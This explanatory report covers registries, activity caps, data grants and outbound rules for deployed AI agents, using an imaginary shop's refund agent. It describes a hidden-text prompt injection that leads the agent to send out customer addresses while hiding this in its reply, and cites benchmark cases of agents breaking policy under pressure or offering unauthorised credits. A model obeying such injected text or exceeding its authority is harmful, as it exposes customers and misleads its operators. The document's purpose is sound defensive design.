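# Registries, activity limits, data permissions and outbound restrictions as controls on deployed AI agents

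## What are the four controls, and what problem are they meant to solve?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with little or no human approval of each step. A program that reads a customer's complaint, finds the order and refunds the money is an agent, but a chatbot that only explains the shop's returns policy is not. There is no agreed definition, but the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes agents as usually planning, deciding and acting with some independence, over several steps, to reach a goal that a user has set.

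Agents act quickly, use the credentials of the organisation that runs them, and take actions that nobody has specified exactly in advance. IMDA considers continuous human oversight impractical at scale and warns that people who approve requests all day come to trust the system too much. Organisations are therefore advised to keep a register of their agents, cap how much each agent may do, limit the data it may read, and restrict where its outputs may go. These four controls limit the consequences of the model's mistakes without changing the model.

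### From a request to an effect

An imaginary online shop has a support agent that reads customer emails, looks up orders, issues refunds of up to €50 and replies by email, with a tool for each job. The head of customer service owns the agent, meaning she answers for what it does and can have it switched off. It can read the support inbox, the shop's returns policy and the order records, which hold names, addresses and purchases. It sends emails to customers and refund orders to the payment provider. This is an ordinary set-up. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) tested a refund agent with similar equipment (a database, a file store and email) for the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*.

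Suppose a customer writes that a €32 kettle arrived broken.

1. A program that surrounds the model puts together one long text. It contains the shop's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of each tool, and the customer's email.
2. The model reads this text and writes a continuation. The continuation can be a reply in plain words or a tool call, which is a request to a program, database or service to read something or do something. Here it is a request to look up the customer's order.
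3. The surrounding program passes the request to the order database, with a credential showing that it comes from the support agent.
4. The database checks the credential and returns the order record, which the program adds to the text.
5. The model reads the longer text and writes another tool call, this time for a refund of €32. The payment provider moves the money. A last call sends the customer an email.

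Baek and colleagues describe the same loop, in which the agent reasons, calls a tool and observes the result, repeating these steps until it finishes the task or hits a resource limit. Some agents also start sub-agents to do part of the task, and each sub-agent runs its own loop.

The model only writes text. A payment happens when other software acts on that text, so software can still refuse the request before it takes effect. An enforcement point is software that allows or refuses an action at this stage, outside the model's own judgement.

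IMDA separates an agent's action-space, meaning what its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, meaning how far it decides for itself how to reach a goal. The controls apply mainly to the action-space. The support agent can still decide, within those limits, whether to refund the kettle.

### Four questions about an agent

An agent registry is the authoritative record of which agents may run, who owns them and what authority each one has. An inventory, strictly speaking, lists the agents that are actually running, whether or not anyone authorised them. The two lists can differ when staff create agents faster than anyone records them, a problem that IMDA discusses as agent sprawl. The other three controls depend on the registry because they have to be applied to a named agent.

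A volume budget caps how much an agent may do or consume in a given period, counted in actions, money, recipients, running time or tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure what a model reads and writes). A limit of €500 in refunds a day is a volume budget, unlike the €50 ceiling on a single refund, which would allow a thousand refunds of €50.

A data grant permits a named agent to read a named data source for a stated purpose and period. For example, a support agent might have a grant to read order records until the end of the year so that it can answer complaints, but no grant to read payroll records.

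An egress rule sets where an agent's outputs may go and what they may contain. The shop might let the agent email only the address on the order, and never include a card number. Such a rule is often an allowlist, a list of what the organisation permits, with everything else refused.

| Control | Failure it bounds | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Agent registry | An agent without an owner keeps running on live credentials | Approved agents, their owners, their authority and each change to it |
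| Volume budget | The agent repeats one mistake hundreds of times | Running totals, and the time at which a cap stopped the agent |
| Data grant | The agent reads records that its task does not need | Who approved access to which source, for what purpose and until when |
| Egress rule | Data or messages reach the wrong recipient | Destinations allowed and refused |

The names of these controls are not standard. A registry may be called an inventory or catalogue, a volume budget a quota or rate limit, a data grant a scope or entitlement, and an egress rule outbound filtering or data-loss prevention. IMDA refers to catalogued identities, rate limits and scoped authorisations. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together, uses "trusted registry", "allow lists" and "data loss prevention". These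 terms are only loosely equivalent. A rate limit usually caps pace, such as requests per minute, while a budget may cap a total. Data-loss prevention usually means inspecting content, while an egress rule may check only the address.

Much of the thinking behind these controls is fifty years old. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) uses "principal" for the entity to which a system grants authority, and which is therefore the unit of accountability. It uses "confinement" for letting a borrowed program use data without being able to release it. It also sets out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user gets only the access the job requires, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. A related principle, that access should rest on permission, supports the allowlist, because a mistake in a list of permissions tends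 to block something legitimate and someone soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through and may go unnoticed.

### Instructions and enforced limits

The shop could write "never refund more than €50" in the system prompt, or it could set the refund service to reject any request above €50. The model reads the instruction in the prompt along with everything else and usually follows it. The setting in the refund service is an enforced limit, so a request for €400 fails regardless of why the model made it.

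Agents don't always follow rules that are given only as instructions. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested agents on 50 simulated airline customer-service tasks in which the company's policy appeared only in the system prompt. An agent passed a task only if it got it right in all four trials. GPT 5.4 passed about 46% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 72%. The failures include legitimate changes that the agents didn't make properly, so the failure rates overstate how often the agents broke the rules. On the 24 tasks where the correct response was to refuse the customer, GPT 5.4 passed 18 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 23. Newer models may well do better, but even an agent that nearly always follows an instruction is still able to break it.

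*Concordat* (2026) more directly compares two agents that were required to get the customer's explicit confirmation before changing anything: a standard agent and one whose software enforced the rule. Both followed the rule with cooperative customers. When customers applied pressure, the standard agent broke it, while the other made no unconfirmed change in any run. In one case, a customer who wanted to downgrade a family's flights answered the standard agent's summary with "I already told you what I want, just do it and stop asking." The agent then made a booking the customer had never requested.

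Enforcing rules can lower an agent's pass rate. In 13 runs in *Concordat*, only the standard agent passed. In 11 of those, the enforcing agent refused repeatedly and then handed the customer to a human, while the standard agent broke the rule and the benchmark gave it credit. Kang and colleagues report a clearer loss. When they added fixed code checks to Claude Sonnet 4.6, its pass rate fell from 72% to 58% because the checks blocked legitimate changes. Such checks examine the details of a tool call but not the conversation, so they cannot determine whether the customer agreed to it. Kang and colleagues propose placing a second model between the agent and its tools to read the whole dialogue. This raised the pass rate to 78%, though the second model can also make mistakes.

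IMDA recommends fixed, system-level rules over prompt instructions, especially for riskier actions. It sees a role for model-based checks where a risk, such as harmful content, is hard to define by rule. The controls in the table are good candidates for fixed rules because ordinary software can compare an amount, a count, a database name or an email address with a list.

Even a model that follows every instruction can break an organisation's policy if it cannot see the relevant facts. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) examines such cases, in which the user has approved the action and it looks valid. For example, the shop's fraud team may have frozen refunds on an account and recorded this in a system that the support agent cannot see. No wording of the prompt will make the agent respect the freeze, but a refund service can enforce it by checking the account's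 status before paying.

### One error and one attack

IMDA treats risk as a function of likelihood and impact, which require different measures. A better model or a clearer prompt makes an email less likely to lead to a wrong action, while a cap limits how bad the worst result can be, even if the likelihood doesn't change.

The first example is an ordinary error with no attacker. A courier strike delays a day's parcels, and 400 customers write to ask where their orders are. The returns policy promises a refund for lost parcels, and the agent treats the late ones as lost. Each refund is within the €50 ceiling, but the shop could still pay out 400 × €50, or €20,000, before anyone checks. A budget of €500 a day would stop the payments after ten €50 refunds, and the other 390 customers would wait for a person.

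Misreadings like this do occur in tests. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes an airline agent that offered to cancel a ticket against policy and added a $100 travel certificate the customer was not entitled to. The conversation ended before the agent could act on its offer, and the agent got full marks on the benchmark. Baek and colleagues ran three agents through 12 everyday tasks with no attacker present, and none completed all of them both correctly and safely. The agents often finished the job but, along the way, read information they did not need or sent it to someone who should not have had it. Twelve tasks are too few to estimate an error rate for real deployments. A rate would also be a poor guide to the courier case, because a single misreading affects every similar email at once. An agent that errs on 1% of emails over a year may make no mistakes for weeks and then several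 hundred in an afternoon.

In a prompt injection attack, an agent reads content containing hidden instructions and follows them as if its user had given them. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a blog post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve the candidate. Developers can close a similar weakness in databases by keeping commands and data strictly apart. A language model receives both as one stretch of text and predicts what comes next, so David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable. He advises designers to concentrate on safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do.

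Models differ considerably in how often prompt injections succeed against them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final reply also gave no sign of it. Contestants could see the conversation before writing their attack, which real attackers usually cannot, and Dziemian and colleagues present the results as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, not as a measure of how often attacks happen in practice. By autumn 2026, attacks reused from the competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against some newer models, although *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with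 Agent Swarms* (2026) concludes that leading models might still be vulnerable to more sophisticated attacks.

A low success rate is less reassuring when attempts are easy to repeat. If each email had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who sent 200 would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, but a stranger can email a support inbox 200 times.

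Suppose one of these emails works. It contains a polite question about delivery, followed by instructions in white type on a white background to look up the last 500 orders and send the names and addresses to an outside account. The agent has valid credentials for the database and email, which makes it a confused deputy, a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into misusing them. The agent sends the customer list out of the shop, and its visible reply is about delivery.

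Least privilege changes the outcome without changing the model. David C relays a rule of thumb that a model's privileges should drop to those of whichever party's information it is processing. For the support agent, this would mean a data grant that covers only the orders of the customer who wrote, provided the shop can verify who that is, and an egress rule that permits replies only to the address on the order. The model may still follow the hidden text and request all 500 records, but the database would reject the lookup and the mail system would reject the outside address. An engineer who notices the rejections can look up the agent's owner in the registry. The attacker gets only what any customer could get by asking, and perhaps a refund of up to €50 that the shop did not owe.

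## What does an agent registry record, and how is it kept accurate?

The shop's mail system has refused 40 messages to an unfamiliar address, and an engineer wants to know why. The log shows which credential the sender used. She still has to find out which agent holds that credential, who can switch the agent off, and whether anyone authorised it to send email. She should be able to look this up in the agent registry, but only if somebody entered the agent and kept the entry up to date.

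### The fields of an entry

Prakash, Lind and Sisodia (2026) note in *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* that registry fields have no standard form. Their proposed hospital registry records what each agent can do, which clinical work is within its scope, and which person or unit is accountable for it. *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, starts from the questions a security team has to answer: which agents exist, where they run, which systems they can reach, which credentials they hold, who approved them and who owns them now. An entry for the support agent might look like this.

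| Field | Entry for the support agent | Why staff need it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | support-agent-01, unchanged for the life of the agent | To match log lines, keys and budgets to one agent |
| Owner | Head of customer service; the operations manager when she is away | To know whom to call, and who can order a shutdown |
| Purpose | Answer customers' emails about orders; refund faulty or lost goods | To judge whether an action or a new permission belongs to the job |
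| Model and version | The provider's model, by exact release; system prompt, version 14 | To know which tests still apply |
| Tools | Read inbox, look up order, issue refund, send email | To see what the agent can do |
| Credentials | Pointers to the keys for the order database, payment provider and mail system | To cut off access quickly |
| Permissions | Read the inbox, returns policy and order records until 31 December; refund up to €50 each and €500 a day; email only the address on the order | To compare with the settings in each system |
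| Lifecycle state | Active (the others are proposed, approved, suspended and retired) | To know whether it should be running |
| Review date | 1 December | To catch an entry that has gone stale |

The credentials field holds pointers to keys so that a thief who breaks into the registry doesn't get the keys themselves. The owner field needs to name a deputy and be checked regularly, because agents can easily stay in use after the people who set them up have left their jobs.

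The permissions field, like an instruction in the prompt, doesn't enforce anything by itself. Suppose a manager raised the limit in the refund service to €500 during a busy week and forgot to lower it. The registry would still show €50, but the agent could refund up to €500. The shop can prevent this by having software generate the service's settings from the registry, or catch it by comparing the two regularly. An entry can also set a ceiling that no later grant may exceed.

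The lifecycle state matters most when an agent is retired. Prakash and colleagues describe tool permissions that outlast the use they were first granted for. When the shop retires the support agent, it has to revoke all three keys as well as update the agent's state in the registry. It should also keep the entry, because a customer may dispute a refund months later and someone will need to know which version of the agent handled it and who was responsible at the time.

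### Registry, inventory and catalogue

The registry can be checked against the inventory of running agents, which can include agents that should not exist. A developer catalogue is meant to help people reuse what their colleagues have built. If the shop's warehouse team wants an agent to answer suppliers' emails, it can search the catalogue for one that already handles email.

Omissions are more serious in the registry than in the catalogue. If an agent is missing from the catalogue, the warehouse team may spend a few weeks duplicating work. An agent missing from the registry has no accountable owner and perhaps no limits. The registry has to include every agent, while the catalogue can leave some out on purpose, such as a payroll agent that no other team should use.

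Vendors often sell one product for all three jobs. Google Cloud, for example, describes its Agent Registry as a catalogue and as a hub for governance and inventory. The word "discovery" can mislead buyers. In Google Cloud's *Key concepts*, it means searching among registered agents, while security staff usually use it to mean finding unregistered ones. A company could therefore buy a registry with excellent "discovery" and still have no way to find unregistered agents.

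Search can also miss entries, which matters more in a registry than in a catalogue. InfoQ (2026), a news site for software developers, reports that in a trial of the preview version of the registry from AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud-computing business, one of three Japanese queries returned nothing until the tester added bilingual descriptions. This is a nuisance for a developer looking for something to reuse, but an engineer investigating an incident might take the empty result to mean that no such agent exists. She should look up the exact credential or identifier instead of searching by description.

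### What counts as one agent

The research firm Gartner forecasts that the average Fortune 500 company will have more than 150,000 AI agents in use by 2028, according to an article by SAP, which sells software for managing agents. The article does not include Gartner's definition of an agent, which can greatly change the count. If the support agent starts a sub-agent for each of the 400 emails about the courier strike, the shop has either one agent or 401, depending on whether sub-agents are counted.

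A workable rule is to give one entry to each system that has one owner, one purpose and one set of permissions, and that can be switched off as a unit. Changes within those bounds are recorded as a new version under the same entry. A change of purpose or a substantial widening of permissions needs new approval and often a new entry.

An identifier assigned by software can't establish whether an agent is still the one its owner approved. Google Cloud gives each agent a permanent identifier, separate from the identity that holds its permissions and from the address of the machine or service where it runs. For agents on Cloud Run, one of Google's hosting services, the identifier includes the project number, the region and the service name. A developer could apparently replace everything inside the service and keep the identifier, while moving the same code to another region would produce a new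 one. The identifier is still useful for linking records, but somebody has to decide whether it still refers to the approved agent.

If the head of customer service adds a sentence to the support agent's prompt telling it to treat any parcel more than five days late as lost, the agent could send out hundreds of refunds after a courier strike, even though the tools, permissions and owner in its registry entry stay the same. The shop should therefore give the prompt a new version number, keep the old text, and require the owner's approval for any change to what the agent decides. Correcting a spelling mistake should not need the same approval. InfoQ reports that in the preview version of AWS's registry, an update to any record sent it back to draft, and its publisher had to submit it for approval again. Rules like that are thorough in principle, but they give busy teams a reason not to update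 their entries.

A new model version is a stronger reason to retest the agent. The support agent is recognisably the same after the switch, but it may follow instructions and resist attacks quite differently, as the models did in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran. The shop can keep the entry, but it should mark the old test results as belonging to the old model. It should also set the agent to use an exact release of the model. If the agent uses a general name that the provider redirects to each new release, the model can change without anyone at the shop changing the agent.

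Short-lived sub-agents are difficult to register in practice. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that agents may start sub-agents, or pass work along a chain, in ways that operators cannot always see. They also recommend giving each agent a distinct identity with its own keys, and denying access to any agent not in the registry. Taken literally, this would require the shop to register each of its 400 sub-agents before it answered an email, and the registry would fill with entries for programs that had run for 30 seconds.

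The sensible compromise is to register each kind of sub-agent once, under the support agent, and to log each individual sub-agent as it starts. The parent's entry lists which kinds it may start, how many at a time, and what each may do. Every sub-agent gets its own temporary credential, which identifies the parent and expires when the job ends. This fits the agencies' recommendation that agents should not delegate without approval unless the delegation has an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom. A sub-agent that needs a tool its parent lacks should have its own entry, because it goes beyond what the parent's owner approved.

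Agents inside bought software are harder to register because the organisation did not build them and may know little about them. Suppose the shop's helpdesk supplier adds a feature that reads incoming complaints and drafts replies, and later an option to send them automatically. Nobody at the shop can see the prompt, and the supplier may change the model without notice. The feature still acts on the shop's data and writes to its customers, so it needs an entry with an owner on the shop's staff, the supplier's name, the data it can reach and instructions for switching it off. If the supplier won't disclose the model, it should be recorded as "unknown" so that the owner can raise it when the contract is up for renewal.

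### Finding unregistered agents

Suppose someone on the support team builds a small agent on her laptop. Every Friday it reads the support inbox through her own login and emails her a summary of the week's complaints. She doesn't think of it as an agent. The shop has several ways to look for it, but each can miss it.

A cloud scan gets a list of everything running in the shop's accounts from the hosting provider. It is good at finding agents on hosting services made for agents and less good at recognising one inside an ordinary program, and it does not cover the laptop.

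Model-usage logs show which accounts and keys have sent requests to a model. They can reveal an agent wherever it runs, provided it uses the company's account. They will miss the laptop agent if she pays for the model herself, and the helpdesk feature because the supplier pays for that model. They also mix agents with people using a chatbot, and the two are hard to tell apart in practice. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% of organisations could not clearly separate human activity from agent activity.

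A search of credential stores lists the keys that the shop has issued and the outside applications that employees have connected to their accounts. This is probably the best way to find bought software, and it also finds keys that belong to agents nobody uses any more. It may show the laptop agent as an application with access to one employee's mailbox, but if the agent signs in with her password, the search can't distinguish it from her.

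The shop combines the results of these methods into an inventory, then has to reconcile it with the registry entry by entry, because the totals can be close even when the lists differ. Suppose the registry lists 12 agents and the scans find 13. Ten might match, leaving two registered agents that the scans did not find and three running agents that are not in the registry. One of the two registered agents handled a Christmas campaign and stopped in January, but its keys still work. The other runs on a service that the scans don't cover. The three unregistered agents are a developer's forgotten trial, the helpdesk feature and the laptop agent.

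For each of the ten matches, the shop should also compare the agent's model, tools and access settings with the entry, because an agent can have the right name but the wrong permissions. For an unlisted agent, it should find whoever is responsible, suspend any access that looks dangerous, and then register the agent or shut it down. Deleting it at once could break a process that somebody depends on.

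Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners goes further than periodic comparison. It recommends that organisations maintain a trusted registry, tie each identity in it to authorised roles, and deny access to any agent or cryptographic key not in the registry. An unregistered agent would otherwise keep working until someone found it. With the denial rule, the order database refuses the agent's requests, which gives its builder a reason to register it.

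Denial relies on credentials, however, and a credential is only indirect evidence of which program is calling. The laptop agent passes the check because it presents an employee's valid login, and a thief who copies the support agent's key will pass too. The agencies warn that such impersonation is easier when organisations share keys between agents or leave them unchanged, and they recommend temporary credentials that expire when the job is complete. They also warn against checking permissions only when an agent starts, because an old "allow" decision can remain in effect after the permission has ended. For the same reason, the shop has to check the registry at each request, or a retired agent may keep issuing refunds until someone restarts it.

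An organization that has never enforced such a rule would be wise to first record what the rule would have refused. A week of records will probably turn up a few legitimate agents that nobody remembered, and the organization can register them before it enforces the rule.

### What the AWS and Google registries detect

AWS released its Agent Registry for general use on 31 August 2026. A publisher submits a record that describes an agent or tool, and a curator approves or rejects it. People and other agents can then search the approved records. A curator can later "deprecate" a record, which removes it from search. An administrator can turn on automatic approval for environments where records don't need review, as AWS suggests for software still in development.

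The general release added automatic detection across all of a company's AWS accounts. According to AWS, it covers two kinds of resource in AgentCore, AWS's platform for agents: runtimes, which host agents, and gateways, which connect agents to tools. Detection works separately in each geographical region, so a company that operates in three regions needs three registries. The first search can take up to 20 minutes. After that, the software adds a record when someone creates a runtime or gateway, updates it when certain settings change, and removes it when someone deletes the resource.

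This is a large improvement on a spreadsheet, but it mostly automates an inventory. The automatically filled fields show where the agent runs and how other software can connect to it. People have to add the owner, purpose, prompt and model themselves, and changing the prompt or model would not update the record. AWS fills in the version field when it first detects the agent and does not update it afterwards, so a record could show version 1 while version 7 is running.

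Approval in this registry controls whether other people can find a record. Automatic detection picks up runtimes that already exist, so an agent can be running before any curator has seen its record. When a later change to a detected agent's connection settings produces a new draft, the approved version stays in search until a curator approves the draft. This is meant to avoid interrupting people who depend on the catalogue, but the record they see may be temporarily out of date. Because AWS removes a detected record along with its runtime, a company that wants to investigate a retired agent needs to have kept the agent's history elsewhere.

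Registration in Google's registry depends more heavily on where and how developers deploy their agents. According to Google Cloud's *Use automatic registration for agents*, agents on its Agent Runtime service register automatically, as do Google's own built-in agents. On its Kubernetes service, which runs packaged programs across a group of machines, a developer has to add a label identifying the program as an agent. On Cloud Run, the developer has to set a flag. Without the flag, Cloud Run treats an agent like any other packaged program, so a security team can't rely on automatic registration there to catch agents that developers fail to declare.

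Automatic registration also covers only agents within a single Google Cloud project. Google Cloud requires manual registration for agents in other projects, on a company's own machines or with other cloud providers. If an agent does not use Agent2Agent, an open protocol through which agents describe themselves to one another, the registry lists it but cannot automatically capture its web address, identity or skills.

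A design from Microsoft uses a monitor to find stale entries. The monitor regularly calls each registered agent to check that it is running and that its description is current. This would catch the Christmas agent in the shop's registry but not the agent on the laptop, because the monitor calls only registered agents.

### Estimating how many agents remain unseen

Comparing two imperfect searches can give a rough estimate of how many agents both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. Suppose a larger company's cloud scan finds 120 agents and a search of its credential store finds 90, with 60 agents on both lists.

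| | Credential search found it | Credential search missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud scan found it | 60 | 60 |
| Cloud scan missed it | 30 | unknown |

The company has seen 60 + 60 + 30 = 150 different agents. The credential search found 60 of the 120 agents that the cloud scan had found, or half. If it finds half of all agents, whether or not the cloud scan can see them, then its 90 agents are half of the total, and the total is 180. In general, if the first search finds *a* agents, the second finds *b*, and *m* are on both lists, the estimate is

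*N* = *a* × *b* / *m* = 120 × 90 / 60 = 180.

So about 30 agents remain unseen. Chance alone makes this estimate uncertain, and under the usual approximation the 95% range for the total number of agents is about 161 to 199.

The larger uncertainty comes from assuming that the searches are independent, meaning that an agent's appearance in one list makes it neither more nor less likely to appear in the other. This assumption fails because some agents are easier to find in both searches. A well-documented agent that a central team built will have a proper cloud account and a properly issued key, so both searches find it, but an employee's experiment may have neither. Because both searches find the same easy cases, the overlap is large and the estimate is too low.

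As an extreme case, suppose the company has another 200 agents on laptops and inside bought software, where neither search can reach them. The searches would still find 120 and 90 agents, with 60 in common, so the formula would still give 180, although the true number would be 380.

Dependence between the searches can also make the estimate too high. If one search mainly covers the company's cloud accounts and the other mainly covers bought software, few agents will appear on both lists. With an overlap of only five, the formula would give 120 × 90 / 5 = 2,160 agents, mostly because the searches looked in different places. Poor matching also raises the estimate. If 15 of the 60 shared agents have different names on the two lists and nobody matches them, the apparent overlap falls to 45 and the estimate rises to 240.

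A third search lets the company test whether some pairs of lists overlap more than they should. However many searches it runs, the estimate will still omit agents that none of them can reach. The estimate is most useful as a warning. If two searches that ought to find the same agents barely overlap, the company has good reason to keep looking, but it should not report "30 unseen agents" to its board as an actual count.

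### How many organisations have an inventory

Surveys suggest that about half of organisations have some list of their agents, and that far fewer have a current one. The best documented is a survey of 285 IT and security professionals that the Cloud Security Alliance conducted in September and October 2025. Strata Identity, which sells software for managing identities, commissioned it. In the Cloud Security Alliance's results, 21% of organisations maintained a real-time registry or inventory, and 32% had records that were not real-time. Another 32% planned to build one within a year, 8% had none and 9% were unsure. (The figures add up to 102%, presumably because of rounding.)

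The survey question covers both registries and inventories, so a "yes" could mean a carefully approved list or an automatic scan that nobody reads. If the 285 respondents were a random sample, the 21% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. A bigger problem is that respondents can report only what they know, so a security manager whose list unknowingly omits 50 agents will still truthfully answer that the company has one.

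Among organisations that kept records, 60% used a custom or standalone database, 42% used the system that manages staff logins, 34% used an internal service registry and 17% used an outside agent platform. These figures total 153%, so some organisations must keep more than one list. Unless those organisations have decided which list prevails when two disagree, none of their lists is authoritative. Only 28% of respondents could reliably trace an agent's actions to a person or system across all their environments, which is what the engineer with the 40 refused emails had to do.

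SAP reports a survey by its LeanIX business in which 98% of companies had deployed agents or planned to, and fewer than half had "visibility into an inventory" of them. This is broadly in line with the Strata survey, but SAP's article omits the sample size and question wording, and SAP sells a product that addresses this lack of visibility. The article also cites a Gartner figure that only 13% of organisations believe they have the right governance for their agents.

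Both sponsors benefit if readers conclude that companies have lost track of their agents, which is a reason to treat the exact percentages with caution. Still, few firms have a complete list. In a later Cloud Security Alliance survey with the security company Token Security, 82% of organisations had agents they did not know about. The Strata survey was also conducted a year ago, before AWS and Google offered the automatic detection described above, so the share of companies with a current inventory may have risen since.

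### Who outside the organisation should see an entry

People outside the shop may also want information about its agent. A customer may want to contest a refused refund, and the payment provider may want to know whether the agent has authority to move money. The shop may also need information about other people's agents. If one sends it 200 refund claims for orders that belong to strangers, the shop can see a series of email addresses, but not who runs the agent or how to have it stopped.

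*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, defines visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. It examines agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to provide this information. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), also by Chan and colleagues, proposes giving each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, an identifier that those who deal with the instance can use to look up information about it. An investigator could then find out whom to question after an incident, and someone facing a malfunctioning agent could find out whom to contact. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) extends the idea to shared systems that tie an agent's actions to a person or company, much as existing internet protocols let a browser check that it has reached the right website.

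Identifying every session requires far more detail than a registry with one entry per agent. It would help the shop block the one session that is sending false claims without blocking everyone who uses the same product. It could also reduce privacy, because if a customer's shopping agent carried the same identifier everywhere, shops could combine their records and work out what she buys. One answer is to separate the identifier from the name behind it, as countries do with car number plates, which anyone can note but only certain authorities can use to look up the keeper. Somebody still has to hold the list of names, keep it secure and decide who may consult it.

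Existing public lists are much coarser. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer and colleagues, documents 30 prominent agents using public information and correspondence with their developers, and finds that most developers share little about safety and evaluations. It can help a buyer compare products, but it does not list the shop's agent and was not intended to.

The European Union's AI Act sets up a database of AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that filters job applications. Once the registration rules apply, providers will have to register these systems, giving their own contact details, each system's purpose and whether it is still on the market. Public authorities that use the systems will have to register too. Most entries will be public, but those for policing, migration and border control will be in a restricted section. Private employers generally won't have to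 register their use of a recruitment agent, so a rejected applicant may find the product in the database without learning that the employer used it. A customer support agent that answers questions about parcels and issues refunds would not normally count as high-risk.

A public registry of every agent would fill these gaps, but the shop would have to report changes to its prompt, model and tools, and attackers could learn from a full entry which systems the agent can reach. A customer with a broken kettle would not need much of that information, and she already knows which shop sold her the kettle. She needs to be told that an agent made the decision, and to be given a reference number for it and a way to reach a person who can change it.

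Attribution is most valuable when the operator is unknown, but the operators with the most to hide are the least likely to register. A legal duty alone would mainly burden operators who already respond when contacted. Registration would have more effect if the services agents need, such as payment providers, email services and cloud hosts, refused to deal with agents that had no accountable owner. This would apply the Five Eyes denial rule between organisations, with the same weakness that an agent using a stolen or borrowed identity would still get through. It would also give those companies a lot of power over who may run an agent. For low-risk agents like the shop's, it seems more proportionate to let the payment provider check the agent's authority and let a regulator or court demand the full registry entry when something has gone wrong.

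## How can an agent's volume of activity be capped?

The registry entry for the shop's support agent allows refunds of up to €500 a day. To enforce this limit, the refund service has to track the agent's daily total and refuse any refund that would take it past €500. The shop could instead cap the number of refunds, the number of emails or the tokens the agent's model uses, but each cap would leave different mistakes unlimited.

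### What to count

| Unit | What a cap on it bounds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | How often the agent can ask other software to do anything | The size of each call: one lookup may return one order or all of them |
| Changes made | Refunds, edits and deletions | Copying data; the difference between fixing a typo and deleting an account |
| Money | The total the agent can pay out | Harm without a price, such as a leaked address |
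| Tokens | The cost of running the model | Effects: a €50 refund takes about as many tokens as a €5 one |
| Recipients | How many addresses the agent can contact | Repeated messages to one person; a mailing list that counts as one address |
| Running time | How long a stuck agent can continue | How much a fast agent does before the time is up |
| Sub-agents running at once | The load on other systems | Work done in sequence: one sub-agent at a time can still answer 400 emails |

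The support agent probably needs at least three of these caps: on euros refunded, on addresses emailed and on the cost of the model.

The cap on model costs is the easiest to buy but a poor substitute for the other two. Redpanda's *Set Up Budgets*, the manual for a data company's agent platform, describes a dollar cap on each agent's use of AI models. Suppose the shop sets this cap at $25 a day and each customer's email costs five cents to process. The agent could then process all 400 emails about the courier strike and pay out €20,000 in refunds without reaching the cap.

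Even a cap on model costs may not cover the whole bill. Redpanda leaves out the cost of the safety checks it runs on agents' requests, and records a cost of zero for calls covered by a user's own subscription. Azure, Microsoft's cloud-computing business, enforces its limits in tokens, while its customers plan in dollars. Because prices differ between models, a token limit doesn't correspond to a fixed dollar amount.

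### Fixed windows and token buckets

The simplest cap uses a fixed window. A counter starts at zero each day, and the software refuses further actions once the counter reaches the limit. Redpanda's daily budgets reset at midnight UTC, its weekly ones on Monday and its monthly ones on the first of the month. Fixed windows are easy to explain and to compare with the accounts, but an agent can use up two allowances in quick succession, one on either side of a reset. With a limit of 100 refunds a day, it could issue 100 at ten to midnight and another 100 just after midnight. A rolling window, which always counts the previous 24 hours, prevents this, but the software has to store the time of each recent action.

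Either kind of window lets an agent use its whole allowance in the first minute. A token bucket also limits the pace. Its tokens are permits to act, unrelated to the tokens that a model reads and writes. The bucket holds at most *b* permits and gains *r* a minute. Each action uses one permit. When the bucket is empty, the software refuses the next action or makes it wait.

Over *T* minutes, the agent can use the permits that were in the bucket at the start, of which there were at most *b*, and those that arrive in the meantime, of which there are at most *rT*. It can therefore take at most

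*b* + *rT*

actions, whenever the period begins. The burst size *b* lets the agent deal with a small backlog at once, and the refill rate *r* sets the pace it can sustain.

A token bucket limits the rate of activity without capping the total. Even a refill rate of ten refunds a minute allows 14,400 a day, so most organisations will want to cap the total as well. Azure's gateway, through which agents' requests to models pass, can limit model tokens per minute and set a quota for a period of between an hour and a year.

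### A bound on the loss

Let *h* be the largest harm that a single action can do, and *T* the time from the first bad action until someone notices and stops the agent. Then

loss ≤ (*b* + *rT*) × *h*.

Suppose the shop kept the €50 ceiling on each refund but replaced the €500 daily budget with a token bucket that allows a burst of 20 refunds and refills at 10 a minute. If the agent starts refunding parcels that are merely late and someone stops it after 30 minutes, it can have issued at most 20 + 10 × 30 = 320 refunds, worth up to €16,000. Adding a cap of 100 refunds a day would reduce the maximum to €5,000, or €10,000 if the half-hour spanned a midnight reset. The €500 daily budget in the registry would reduce it to €500, or €1,000 across a reset.

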